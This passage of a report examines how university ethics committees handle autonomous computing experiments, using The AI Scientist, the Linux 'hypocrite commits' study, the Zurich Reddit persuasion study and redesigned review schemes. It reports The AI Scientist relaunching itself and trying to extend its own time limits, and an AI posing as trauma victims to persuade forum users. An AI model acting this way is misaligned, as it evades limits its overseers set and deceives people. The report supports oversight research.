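Publishing decisions would make capture easier to detect. If universities published each decision with its reasons, the conflicts of interest members declared and the names of those who withdrew, researchers could start to make comparisons that are missing now, such as whether studies with large grants pass more easily than similar studies without them. The student might reasonably object that rivals would copy the idea, but the university could wait to publish until the experiment was over. Publication could also make a committee that fears embarrassment even more cautious, and the committee could easily describe an embarrassing study as having "insufficient benefit".

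Appeals help with that problem if the people who hear them do not report to the managers who wanted the refusal. A student whose harmless examination study was blocked could appeal. But the owner of a server that the agent might attack cannot appeal against an approval, because they do not know the experiment exists. If only applicants can appeal, the process can correct mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals. A university could make the process fairer by letting any adviser who objected to an approval refer the application to a second committee before the experiment starts.

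## Cases in which committees met autonomous or technical computing experiments

Three university ethics committees have dealt with computing experiments that have something in common with the student's. A Canadian board approved an experiment with an AI system that does its own research. An American board ruled that a study of the Linux kernel was outside its remit. A Swiss committee gave advice on a study in which AI wrote comments on Reddit, and the researchers ignored the advice. None of these experiments involved a self-improving agent, but all three affected people outside the university, and each committee's actions are fairly well documented in the public record.

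### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a set of language models that generates ideas in machine learning, writes and runs code to test them, and writes papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested whether those papers could pass human peer review. With the organisers' agreement, they submitted three to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two were below it. The researchers withdrew all three, as they had planned to do regardless of the result.

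The Behavioural Research Ethics Board of the University of British Columbia (UBC) approved the experiment. According to Lu and colleagues' ethics statement, the human participants were the workshop's peer reviewers. The researchers had to tell them that a small number of submissions came from an AI, though not which ones, and reviewers could decline to review such papers. The paper's list of contributions describes the ethics application as one for "the workshop experiments". The approval therefore seems to have covered showing reviewers AI-written papers, but not building or running the system that wrote them.

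The board's conditions suited that question. Reviewers lost some time and did not know which authors were machines, but they had a warning and a way out. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the account of the company that developed the system with university researchers, adds that the team settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening reviewers. The workshop received 43 submissions, so the chance that a given paper came from the AI was

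3 / 43 = 0.07

or 7%. There is one oddity in the record. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), a technical report on the same experiment, states that reviewers knew in advance that some papers might be AI-generated, and also that they learned of the experiment only after the review. Both could be true if the early notice mentioned AI papers without describing the study.

No published account by the researchers, the company or the university mentions that the board examined the risks of automating AI research or asked how the researchers contained the system while it ran its experiments. The board may have done so, because an ethics statement rarely reports everything a board discussed.

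The committee could have asked useful questions about containment. The AI Scientist had minimal sandboxing, and the researchers reported unexpected behaviour. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew out of control. In another, it saved its work so often that it used nearly a terabyte of storage. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. On a shared cluster like the student's, the first two faults could have disrupted other groups' work. The researchers now strongly recommend a strict sandbox with restricted internet access.

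The board's remit is the simplest explanation for the scope of its approval, since Canadian policy limits ethics review to research with people or human biological materials. The case of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving agent, supports this explanation. Four of the five people who built it also worked on the AI Scientist. They obtained approval for the workshop experiment but did not need it for the agent, which had no human participants. They appear to have followed the rules in both cases.

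One of those four, the doctoral student Shengran Hu, said in UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) that the AI Scientist "opens doors to recursive self-improvement", because such a system could use its discoveries to become better at making more. His remark shows that a board can consider only the peer reviewers when it approves part of a research programme that the university's own staff and students connect with recursive self-improvement. It does not show that the board overlooked something it knew about, because he spoke long after the approval and was discussing what might come next.

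A lack of independence does not seem to have been the problem. Several researchers worked for Sakana AI as employees or consultants, but the company did not pay the principal investigator, Jeff Clune, and Lu and colleagues report that the university reviewed and approved these arrangements under its conflict of interest policy. The record has no information on how much the board's members knew about machine learning.

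The same limit could apply if the student added a small survey to the project. If twenty programmers rated the agent's code, the experiment would have human participants and the committee would have to review it. It might then ask how the student recruited the programmers and stored their answers, while the agent's internet connection remained outside its remit.

### "Hypocrite commits" and the Linux kernel

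The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers and phones. Programmers send in proposed changes, called patches, and the kernel's developers review them. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether an attacker could plant a security flaw by sending a patch that fixed a minor fault but quietly introduced a worse one. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" and sent several to the developers from anonymous email accounts, without asking for consent.

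According to a statement by the program committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, four reviewers placed it in the top 5% of submissions (IEEE S&P, 2021). One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody took it up. In November 2020, after the paper had been accepted, the authors posted its abstract on Twitter, and several people objected that they had experimented on human beings. The conference's chairs asked the authors to consult the university's IRB only after these objections, although the study is sometimes described as a case in which peer reviewers spotted the problem and sent the authors to their ethics board.

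The authors submitted a form asking whether the study counted as human-subjects research. The board ruled that it did not, which put it outside the board's jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper. In April 2021 an unrelated project by the same group revived the controversy, and the whole program committee investigated. It concluded that the authors had given the board too little detail about the experiment and that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. It also found that the researchers would have learned at least as much from an experiment on a simulated open-source project, with much less potential for harm. The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper.

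The board ruled only on whether it had jurisdiction over the experiment, not on whether the experiment was safe or ethical. That ruling may have been defensible, since members of the program committee still disagreed about whether the developers were human subjects after more than 170 recorded exchanges. But the conference had treated the ruling as a reason to keep the paper, so a finding that the board lacked jurisdiction had much the same effect as an approval.

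The largest potential harm would have fallen on people whom a human-subjects board does not usually consider. If a flawed patch had reached a released version of the kernel, anyone running Linux could have been exposed to it. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) notes that IRBs exist to evaluate harm to human subjects, while much of the possible harm from AI research is to society. Much of the possible harm from this study, and from the flawed code that the student might publish, is also to society.

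It is harder to say whether the board lacked expertise. It might have recognised the danger if the researchers had described the experiment fully, or it might not have understood how a two-line patch can weaken a computer. The conference's specialist reviewers understood this and had the full paper, but four of them recommended acceptance. They were mainly judging the quality of the research. A security researcher on the university's board would have helped only if asked to look for harm.

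The researchers had already sent their patches when they consulted the board, so even a refusal would have come too late to protect anyone. The chairs later called their request a mistake, because researchers should get such a ruling before they start.

The study does not seem to have introduced any flaw into the kernel. The program committee traced five patches. The researchers had sent one by accident, and it was unrelated to the paper. Another was valid, and the developers accepted it. The other three contained bugs, and the developers rejected them, though not necessarily because they noticed the bugs. The committee learned this only by examining the patches, and found the paper's description of them ambiguous and in places misleading.

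Something similar happened with the AI Scientist's successful paper. The system's builders inspected the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could seriously distort the results. *The AI Scientist-v2* reprints two of the three workshop reviews, and neither mentions the overlap. In both cases, capable reviewers relied on a written description, and people who later looked at the code found faults that were not apparent from the description. The student's committee will also have only a description, unless it asks somebody to test the sandbox.

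Sri Ramulu and colleagues conclude that a board's ruling alone may not be enough to settle whether security research is ethical, and *Reflection, Education, Consistency* lists the case among the controversies that increased the field's interest in ethics. Security conferences have since set up their own ethics committees. The Minnesota board's remit and the thin application are enough to explain its ruling, and nothing in the conference's account suggests that the board was protecting its researchers or its university.

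### AI-written comments on Reddit

The Swiss case is different because the committee identified the main problems in advance. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to take part in discussions on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and the researchers measured how persuasive the AI could be. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and its members did not know they were part of a study.

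Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They admitted breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

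The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had seen the plan in April 2024. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the study was one of four proposed and the only one with AI bots. It clearly fell within the committee's remit, which covers research both on and with people under the committee's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020).

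The committee told the researchers that the Reddit study was "exceptionally challenging". According to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it recommended that they justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. They could hardly have run the study as they did if they had followed the last two recommendations. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not heed the advice.

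The Zurich researchers were apparently free to ignore the ethics committee's assessment. The university told Ho (2025) that such assessments are recommendations without legal force and that researchers are responsible for carrying out their own projects, although news reports often describe the study as approved. A Canadian board can refuse a study or stop one that is under way. The Zurich committee could see the problem but had no such power, so more expertise would have made little difference.

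The researchers also changed the experiment after the review. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* explains that they originally planned for the AI to make arguments based on values. They later had it guess users' age, race, gender, politics and location, and write replies tailored to each person. They did not go back to the committee, and the forum's moderators criticised them for this in a notice preserved by the AI Incident Database.

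This is probably the most useful part of the case for the student's committee. In Zurich, people made one important change over several months, and the committee did not hear of it. The student's agent might change itself several times a day, so the committee would have to say beforehand which changes the agent may make alone and which must stop the run. For example, it might let the agent rewrite the tool that opens files, but would stop the run if the agent gained access to a new part of the network.

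The moderators complained to the university after the researchers told them about the study. By their account, the faculty's ethics commission investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It said it had no power to block publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the study yielded important insights and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and rejected the idea that it was low-risk. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that participants have to know about a study's risks even when those risks are low. So even a correct estimate of the risk would not have settled whether the researchers needed consent.

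The commission that called the risks minimal was apparently the same body that had reviewed the plan. This weakens its independence, since a finding of serious harm might have reflected badly on its own review. But the evidence for capture is slight, because the commission did issue a warning and its original advice was stricter than what the researchers wanted to do.

The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, that none of its researchers or students were involved by then, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. That is difficult to reconcile with a formal warning from one of its commissions. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university or a group of individuals had conducted the research. The student's committee could face a similar problem if the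 student graduated and took the agent to a company. The committee's conditions might have no force there, and the student's university might reasonably say that the run was no longer its project.

The researchers eventually apologised and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, voluntarily decided not to publish. The university said the committee intended to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. Under its later guidance, the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee will not register a study after data collection has begun, which would rule out a late application like the one in Minnesota. It also registers group applications on the condition that no later change turns a "no" on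 its checklist into a "yes". It is unclear whether the Reddit study prompted either rule. Stricter review would achieve little if researchers could still disregard its result.

### Asking for a copy

In both controversial cases, researchers could have reduced the danger by working on a simulation or a copy. The IEEE program committee suggested using a simulated software project instead of the live kernel. The Reddit moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of their forum, without experimenting on its members.

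A committee member can ask whether an experiment could run on a copy of a forum or software project without knowing anything about machine learning. The researcher may have a good reason to refuse, since a downloaded forum cannot show whether a person changes their mind, and a simulated project may lack the overworked developers who make a real one vulnerable. Neither reason applies to the student's experiment, because it measures how well an agent writes code, which does not depend on how anyone else reacts.

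When researchers can't use a copy, they can sometimes tell people part of the truth. The workshop's reviewers knew that some papers came from an AI but could not tell which, so the test remained blind. A general notice on r/ChangeMyView might similarly have preserved some of the Reddit study, though it would have made users more suspicious and the results harder to interpret. The moderators might also have refused. They said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but would not accept researchers manipulating their members.

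### The missing precedent

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a university ethics committee assessing a self-improving agent for loss of containment or downstream harm. The two closest examples are the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had no ethics review, and the AI Scientist, whose published ethics approval concerns peer reviewers.

Some committees may still have done this, since committees seldom publish their files. A departmental committee could have questioned a student about a sandbox without anyone outside hearing of it. Researchers may also leave a review out of their papers. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the papers using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". If a committee refused to approve a dangerous agent, there would probably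 be no paper about it.

Still, a committee that received the student's application tomorrow would have no earlier decision to consult, so it could not learn what another university had required of such an agent or whether those conditions had worked.

The cases that did become public are also a poor guide to how often committees fail. Journalists wrote about the Linux and Reddit studies because people were angry. Nobody reports that a committee asked a sensible question and a researcher changed a network setting. The effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that committees review 1,000 technical experiments and handle 20 of them badly. If half of the bad reviews become public, but only one in a thousand of the good ones, the public will hear of about ten failures and one success. The share of failures among the known cases would be

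10 / (10 + 1) = 0.91

or 91%, although the committees had handled 98% of the experiments well.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. The outcry over the Reddit study began after the researchers themselves told the moderators about it. If they had not, the committee's ignored advice would probably never have become public.

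## Trials of redesigned review

Several universities have changed what ethics review covers, who does it or when it happens, partly because ordinary committees often have no authority to review AI research. Stanford University has published measurements of its version. Most of the other designs are documented only in rules, procedures or proposals, so there is little evidence of their effects.

### Ethics review as a condition of funding

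Stanford's Ethics and Society Review started in 2020. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed it, wanted a review that dealt with harm to society and that researchers could not skip. Most AI research at Stanford never reached the university's IRB, but researchers there, as elsewhere, were often looking for money. The designers therefore made an agreement with a large AI institute on campus, which would not release a grant until the researchers had completed the review. It works as follows:

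1. The researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world. It also gives a principle for reducing each risk and explains how the project will follow it.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from the same broad field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The researchers see only the comments.
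4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and decides which to recommend at once and which need a reply from the researchers.
5. Researchers who have to reply do so in writing or at a meeting, sometimes more than once, until the panel is satisfied or gives up.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision.

The first panel had members from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. Members comment anonymously in the first round, so they can criticise a colleague's project with less personal risk.

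The designers had to change the statement early on because researchers were naming risks and then arguing that they were unlikely. Researchers must now say what they will do about each risk. This makes an empty answer harder to write, though "we will run the agent in a sandbox" would still meet the requirement.

One of the first large grants was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and whose data would train them. It also noticed that a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those most at risk of dropping out. The researchers promised to design for a classroom with a teacher present, test the system with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. The point about rewards is encouraging because it resembles the gaming problem in the doctoral student's experiment. A mixed panel recognised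 that a system could score well in the wrong way, at least where pupils would be harmed.

### What the panels raised

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the 35 seed projects into 14 themes. The table shows the most common themes and counts an issue for the panel only if the researchers had not already mentioned it.

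| Issue | Projects where researchers raised it | Projects where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Unrepresentative data or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty tools or user error | 2 | 4 |

The panel raised at least one new issue in 26 of the 35 projects. This is some of the best evidence that a redesigned review can supply knowledge that applicants lack. But the statements were short, and one researcher said in an interview that the team had already thought of most of what the panel mentioned. Nobody checked whether the issues were important, and nobody planted a serious risk in a proposal to test whether the panel would find it.

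In addition, 18 of those 26 projects did not have to reply. The share of projects that could go ahead without answering the panel's new point was therefore

18 / 26 = 0.69

or 69%. Many of these points were probably minor, and researchers may have acted on them anyway. But if a panel member did ask what else the student's agent could reach over the internet, the question would protect nobody unless someone had to answer it.

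The study did not measure whether two panels would make the same comments. Its average kappa of 0.96 describes how well two researchers agreed when sorting comments into themes, so it is not comparable with the 0.29 for the English health committees. Bernstein and colleagues expect different members to feel similar levels of concern about a proposal, but say that the specific concerns need a proper study.

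### Whether the projects changed

The survey went to the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and researchers from 23 of them replied. Of the respondents, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project. Among those who had to reply to the panel, the figure was 67%. (The percentages fit 26 respondents better than 23, so a few projects probably sent more than one reply.)

If the 58% holds for the 23 projects, and none of the 12 silent projects changed, the share of all projects that the review influenced would be

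(0.58 × 23) / 35 = 0.38

If all 12 silent projects changed, it would be

(0.58 × 23 + 12) / 35 = 0.72

So the true share of researchers who would report an influence could be anywhere from 38% to 72%.

"Influenced" can also mean very little. Of the 16 researchers who gave interviews, only four could name a specific part of their project that had changed. One of these four was on a team that reorganised its whole project around privacy. Six were still at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five saw no effect, and the last had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

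Some researchers found writing the statement useful in itself. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Another felt that the later rounds were "busy work" because the panel wanted an answer that was never going to change the design. The survey cannot show which reaction was more common.

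All the respondents were willing to go through the review again. However, the survey covered only projects that the institute already wanted to fund, and all of them eventually received the panel's support. Applicants who have just won a grant are likely to think well of the process.

The participants may also have cared more about ethics than their colleagues did, since a few said they had chosen this grant programme because of the ethics review. Making the review compulsory stops applicants from opting out, but researchers who dislike it can look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the study also had no comparison group and no record of what participants thought beforehand. Some projects might have changed in the same way after an ordinary conversation with a colleague.

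### The later years

The scheme has lasted even though it relies on busy professors. Stanford HAI (2024), which pays the grants, and members of the review told the National Science Foundation in a letter that the scheme had handled more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, loss of privacy in 45%, and errors by the tool or model in 34%.

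These shares are higher than the first year's, but they do not show that AI research became more dangerous or panels more observant. The later figures seem to combine the issues researchers raised with those panels raised, and the categories have changed. The instructions also now list common risks, so applicants are more likely to mention them. One researcher in the first study had warned that a more detailed form might make the statements "template-y".

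The letter does not update the 58%, so the best evidence on whether projects change is still from the first year. It does describe a case closer to the student's than any of the early ones. A team building a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic realised that other people could use it to design poisons. The researchers proposed to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor its actual use. The panel pressed for more, and the team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back for help. The review then began developing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

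According to Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the institute still requires the statement, and the review's recommendations are now one of the criteria for choosing winners. This gives the panel more influence than it would have if it only checked projects the institute had already picked. It may also give researchers a reason to play down risks, because a worrying statement could lose them the grant.

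### The student's application at Stanford

Only faculty members can lead an application, but the supervisor could include the student in a team. The programme offers up to $75,000, and a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would cost about $22,000. But if the university's cluster is free and the laboratory already has money to pay for the language model, nobody needs the grant, so the review never takes place.

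If the supervisor does apply, the panel would be well placed to ask about the release of the code. In Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, it tells researchers to think about what happens when the work "leaves the lab". A panel that was dissatisfied with a notice about intended uses of a toxicity tool would probably not accept "we will release the code for research use" either. It might ask for a security inspection before the release, or ask the student to publish the method but hold back the best version.

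The panel would be much less likely to ask about the two-week run. The instructions assign risks that arise during research to the IRB and those that arise afterwards to the Ethics and Society Review. But the IRB deals only with human participants. If the agent broke into an outside server in the second week, the victim would not be a participant and the research would still be under way, so neither body would clearly be responsible. A panel member could still raise the matter, but the instructions would have discouraged the supervisor from writing about it.

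A panel would probably also miss the lack of a hidden test set. This looks like a question of method, and the first-year panels raised such questions in only two of 35 projects. A panel did notice a bad measure of success in the AI tutor case, but that measure would have hurt pupils, while the one in the student's project would not obviously hurt anyone. The institute's scientific reviewers might catch the problem instead.

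Nobody in the process would decide when to stop the run. Bernstein and colleagues planned to look at projects again through each project's yearly report to the funder, which would come too late to stop a two-week experiment. If the panel and the supervisor could not agree on a safeguard, the decision would go to the institute's leaders, who would already have wanted to fund the project.

### Committees of computing specialists

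Another approach is to keep an ordinary ethics committee but fill it with people from the applicant's field. The University of Twente in the Netherlands has four committees for different subjects. The one for computer and information science covers AI, cyber security, robots, wearable devices and the design of software for people. Under the university's 2019 policy, reviews should take account of the environment and of people whom the results might affect, which on paper is much broader than protecting participants.

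The University of Twente's *Checklist for submitting a research proposal to the Ethics Committee* gives applicants different questions depending on the type of research. A student's supervisor must approve the request. In the procedure the university presented when the committee began, trivial cases receive automatic positive advice, one member reviews each simple case, and two or more review each complex one. A university-wide committee handles controversial cases and objections.

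Almost everything would depend on that first sorting of the student's application. Two reviewers who knew AI and security would probably ask for a mirror of the package library, a test of the sandbox and a hidden set of tasks. They might also ask who could shut down the agent at the weekend. But if the checklist treated a project with no participants and no personal data as trivial, the student could receive automatic approval, and neither reviewer would see the application. A university that sets up a specialist committee needs to ask about autonomous software in its first few screening questions, or the specialists' knowledge may go unused.

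Even a full review would leave some gaps. The policy refers to people affected by the *results* of research, so it may not cover the owner of a server the agent attacks during the run, though a sensible committee would probably consider the owner anyway. The last step in the committee's outline is "Carry out research – the best part!", so it lists no checks once a project has started. The reviewers may also work in the same faculty as the supervisor, which creates conflicts of interest. The University of Twente's *Research Ethics Policy* provides for appeals and quality assurance, which could help with unfair decisions, but there seem to be no published results comparing the committee's reviews with those of a general committee.

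The committee's chair, Dennis Reidsma, has designed a questionnaire that advises applicants before they submit. In the University of Twente's *'Pre-ethics tool' makes Ethics Assessment of research proposals less time-consuming*, he says he expects it to save time and produce more complete applications. That seems likely, but it is less certain that the projects will become safer, since advice before submission can also teach applicants which answers will pass.

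At City St George's in London, a computer science committee reviews low- and medium-risk projects, while high-risk projects go to a university-wide committee or a suitable outside one. Sending the hardest cases to a more senior body makes sense, but if the student's agent counted as high-risk, its review could pass from people who understand sandboxes to people who do not. The senior committee would then need advice from the specialists, and someone would have to check that it asked for it.

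Computer scientists on an ethics committee can lack relevant training or experience. In Leiden University's *How does the ethics committee work?* (2023), the computer scientist Suzan Verberne says she has no training in ethics and relies on experience and common sense. Most applications to her committee concern science communication, programming education, or research with robots and people. Such a committee could have excellent technical members who have never reviewed an autonomous agent together.

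### Conferences and companies

Conference ethics committees can draw on specialists from many universities, so their members are less likely to be close colleagues of the applicant. Security conferences, including IEEE S&P, set up such committees after the Linux controversy. In 2020, NeurIPS rejected some papers and required changes to others after consulting its ethics advisers, but nobody has counted the harms this prevented or tested whether a second group of advisers would have made the same choices. The conference's experiments in which two panels reviewed the same papers measured agreement on whether to accept them, not on ethics.

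A conference reviews finished work, so it could influence what the student releases but not what the agent does during the run. Princeton CITP's *Getting serious about research ethics* adds that reviewers often have to judge a whole method at a single point, and that researchers have little chance to fix problems after a rejection. It also describes a better approach, which researchers had to choose before the experiment. A Princeton team built its own node on the university's network and attacked that, so ordinary internet users faced no risk.

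Companies can review work earlier because they control the staff and the computers. Microsoft Research has run an ethics programme since 2013 that looks at effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals, and the Stanford designers drew on it. A company's reviewers may know much more about new models than a university's do, but they work for the organisation that hopes to profit from the research. Bernstein and colleagues do not report any results from Microsoft's programme. Company review would matter to the student only if a company were a partner in the project.

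### Changing the rules about what needs review

Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* takes the simplest approach. All research at the American university that uses AI or machine learning needs IRB review, whether or not it involves people. The student's application would therefore certainly reach the board, which most universities can't guarantee. But the rule gives the board no extra knowledge and no new questions to ask. A historian who uses AI to transcribe old letters may also have to apply. The university expects that most AI projects may qualify for exemption, and if hundreds of harmless ones arrive, members could easily get into the habit of exempting everything.

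MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) has almost the opposite strengths. It gives boards good questions about AI that changes during a study, such as how far the system may adapt, who checks each update, and what would trigger a new review or a return to an earlier version that worked. The student's committee should ask these questions, with small changes, about stopping the run. But the second question in the framework's opening decision tree is whether the research involves human participants. If it doesn't, review is generally not required, so the student would leave the process before reaching the questions about changing AI.

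The framework is also meant to make reviews more consistent, and its shared questions may well do that. It was a joint project with WCG, one of the two companies that dominate commercial ethics review in the United States, and its task force included staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and drug companies. These companies brought relevant experience, and nothing in the framework looks like a favour to them, but a university adopting it should know that they helped to write it.

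*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes a new body modelled mainly on the biosafety committees that American institutions use to review work with altered genes and dangerous organisms. Biosafety review is a better precedent for the student's agent than drug trial review, because biosafety committees judge whether something could escape. Jordan's committee would have at least seven members with expertise in AI design and programming, one of them from outside the institution. Applicants would fill in a form on network access, cybersecurity, industry ties and plans for publishing the results. The riskiest projects would go on to a federal committee, and the public could look up projects in a register.

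The design comes close to covering the student's case. It requires federal advice, including on containment, for projects that deploy a "self-replicating or self-correcting" system in a loosely controlled, networked environment. But it also sorts AI into four risk groups, mainly by how much the AI interferes with human decision-making and welfare. An agent that edits Python code does not obviously interfere with anyone's decisions. One committee might therefore put it in the lowest group, where the student need only notify the committee, while another seeks federal advice. Jordan wanted risk groups partly to reduce variation between committees, but these groups would need redrafting to do that.

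She also warns that earlier review bodies have suffered from capture by powerful interests and from narrow membership. Her proposal has not been tried, and its federal committee would need an act of Congress.

*Pushing the Limits* also extends review beyond participants, in this case to the environmental harm caused by computing. Its survey of 24 leading British universities found 22 research ethics policies. Thirteen mentioned the environment, but most of those didn't specify how much harm would require a review. The paper therefore proposes four yes-or-no questions, and a "yes" to any of them would require one. Does the research need specialist hardware, such as graphics processors? Does it use cloud computing for scale or convenience? Does it need much more computation or storage than ordinary desktop software? Does it rely on services that do any of these things, such as large language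 models?

Reviewers would then look for seven things in the application, including evidence that the computing is necessary, an estimate of its carbon emissions and an account of the outside services the project depends on. Researchers would consider the effects of their work now, in five years and in ten. The paper doesn't report a trial of any of these proposals.

The student uses a commercial language model, so the answer to the fourth question is yes. The environmental route would bring the experiment before a committee even though it has no participants, and the question about outside services might lead a curious reviewer to ask what the agent connects to. But the seven criteria concern energy, data and equipment, so the student could satisfy all of them with an efficient agent that nobody had contained. The questions would also send much modern research to committees, including any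 project that uses a chatbot to analyse data, so committees would need many more reviewers or a quicker way to deal with small cases.

The table compares these designs. Apart from Stanford's figures and NeurIPS's decisions, its entries describe what each design might be expected to do.

| Design | Status | Expertise | Consistency | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | In use, first year measured | Panel added issues in 26 of 35 seed projects | Not measured | Anonymous comments help, but the funder decides |
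| Twente's computing committee | In use | Should be high if a specialist sees the case | Not measured | Reviewers may be the applicant's colleagues |
| Conference committees | In use, some decisions reported | Usually high in computing | Not measured for ethics | Fewer local ties, but possible rivals |
| Company review | In use at Microsoft | Good knowledge of new models | Not measured | The company reviews its own work |
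| Jordan's committee | Proposal | AI specialists required | Risk groups might help if clearer | Asks about industry ties |
| MRCT Center framework | Published guidance | Supplies questions for boards | Shared questions might help | Company staff helped to write it |
| Marymount University rule | In force | No direct effect | Same entry rule for all AI projects | No direct effect |
| *Pushing the Limits* | Proposal | Supplies questions about energy and equipment | Yes-or-no screening might help | No direct effect |

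### One committee for many sites

None of these designs deals directly with committees that reach different verdicts on the same study. The most obvious remedy is to let one committee decide for every site. Amsterdam has a similar arrangement. According to the University of Amsterdam, a single ethics committee for information sciences advises the directors of three computing institutes.

Single review saves researchers from sending the same form to dozens of committees, but it can make reviewing look more reliable than it is. Take the cystic fibrosis study that went to 31 American boards, of which seven judged the risk to be minimal and 24 gave it a full review. If one of those boards, chosen at random, had decided for all the sites, the chance that every site would have treated the risk as minimal is

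7 / 31 = 0.23

or 23%. In the other 77% of cases, every site would have followed a full review. Either way the record would show perfect agreement, although the boards' opinions would be just as divided as before. The disagreement would have disappeared because nobody asked the other 30 boards, and the record would contain nothing to suggest that the chosen board was right.

Disagreement between committees is a nuisance, but it is also a sign that somebody has made a mistake or that the question is hard. Review by a single committee gives no such sign, so universities could send a small sample of applications to a second committee that does not know the first one's decision.

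Single review has two advantages for experiments whose harm can spread. A shared committee could afford specialists in machine learning and security whom a small university would never hire. It would also prevent the most permissive committee from deciding the outcome. In the earlier example, three independent committees all refused a dangerous proposal only 6.4% of the time, whereas one committee deciding for every site would refuse it 40% of the time. However, a mistaken refusal would also apply everywhere.

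Single review usually covers one study at several sites, so three students building similar agents in separate studies at three universities would still go to three committees unless the universities agreed to share one for this type of research. A shared committee would be further from each student's department, which should reduce favours between colleagues. But companies and funders would have more reason to try to influence it, since they would need to win over only one body.

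### Past decisions and the models that search them

Committees could instead remain separate and learn from each other's decisions, as courts do. At present, they often cannot learn from their own past decisions. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of a searchable record of past decisions and outcomes slows reviews and makes them less consistent. They propose giving each committee a language model adapted to its work.

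The model would first be trained further on research ethics literature and the board's own documents. When a new application arrived, a search system would find the past cases, local policies and regulations closest to it in meaning and pass them to the model. The model could then flag that the board had required an extra safeguard in a similar study last year, or that the application contradicted itself. Board members would still make the difficult judgements and the final decision.

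This could reduce inconsistency caused by forgetfulness. It would do less for the student's committee, which has no earlier case of a self-improving agent to find. If the form calls the project "automated optimisation of research software", the closest matches will probably be ordinary software projects, nearly all of which the committee will have approved or exempted. A consistency check would then favour approval only because the form made the project look like ordinary software.

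A record of decisions can also preserve a mistake, such as a first committee's failure to ask what a sandbox blocks. The record would be more useful if it included what happened afterwards, such as whether the agent tried to reach a blocked address and whether the safeguards held. Committees could then follow the precedents that worked. Jordan's public register would be a good place for this information, with sensitive details withheld until a project ended.

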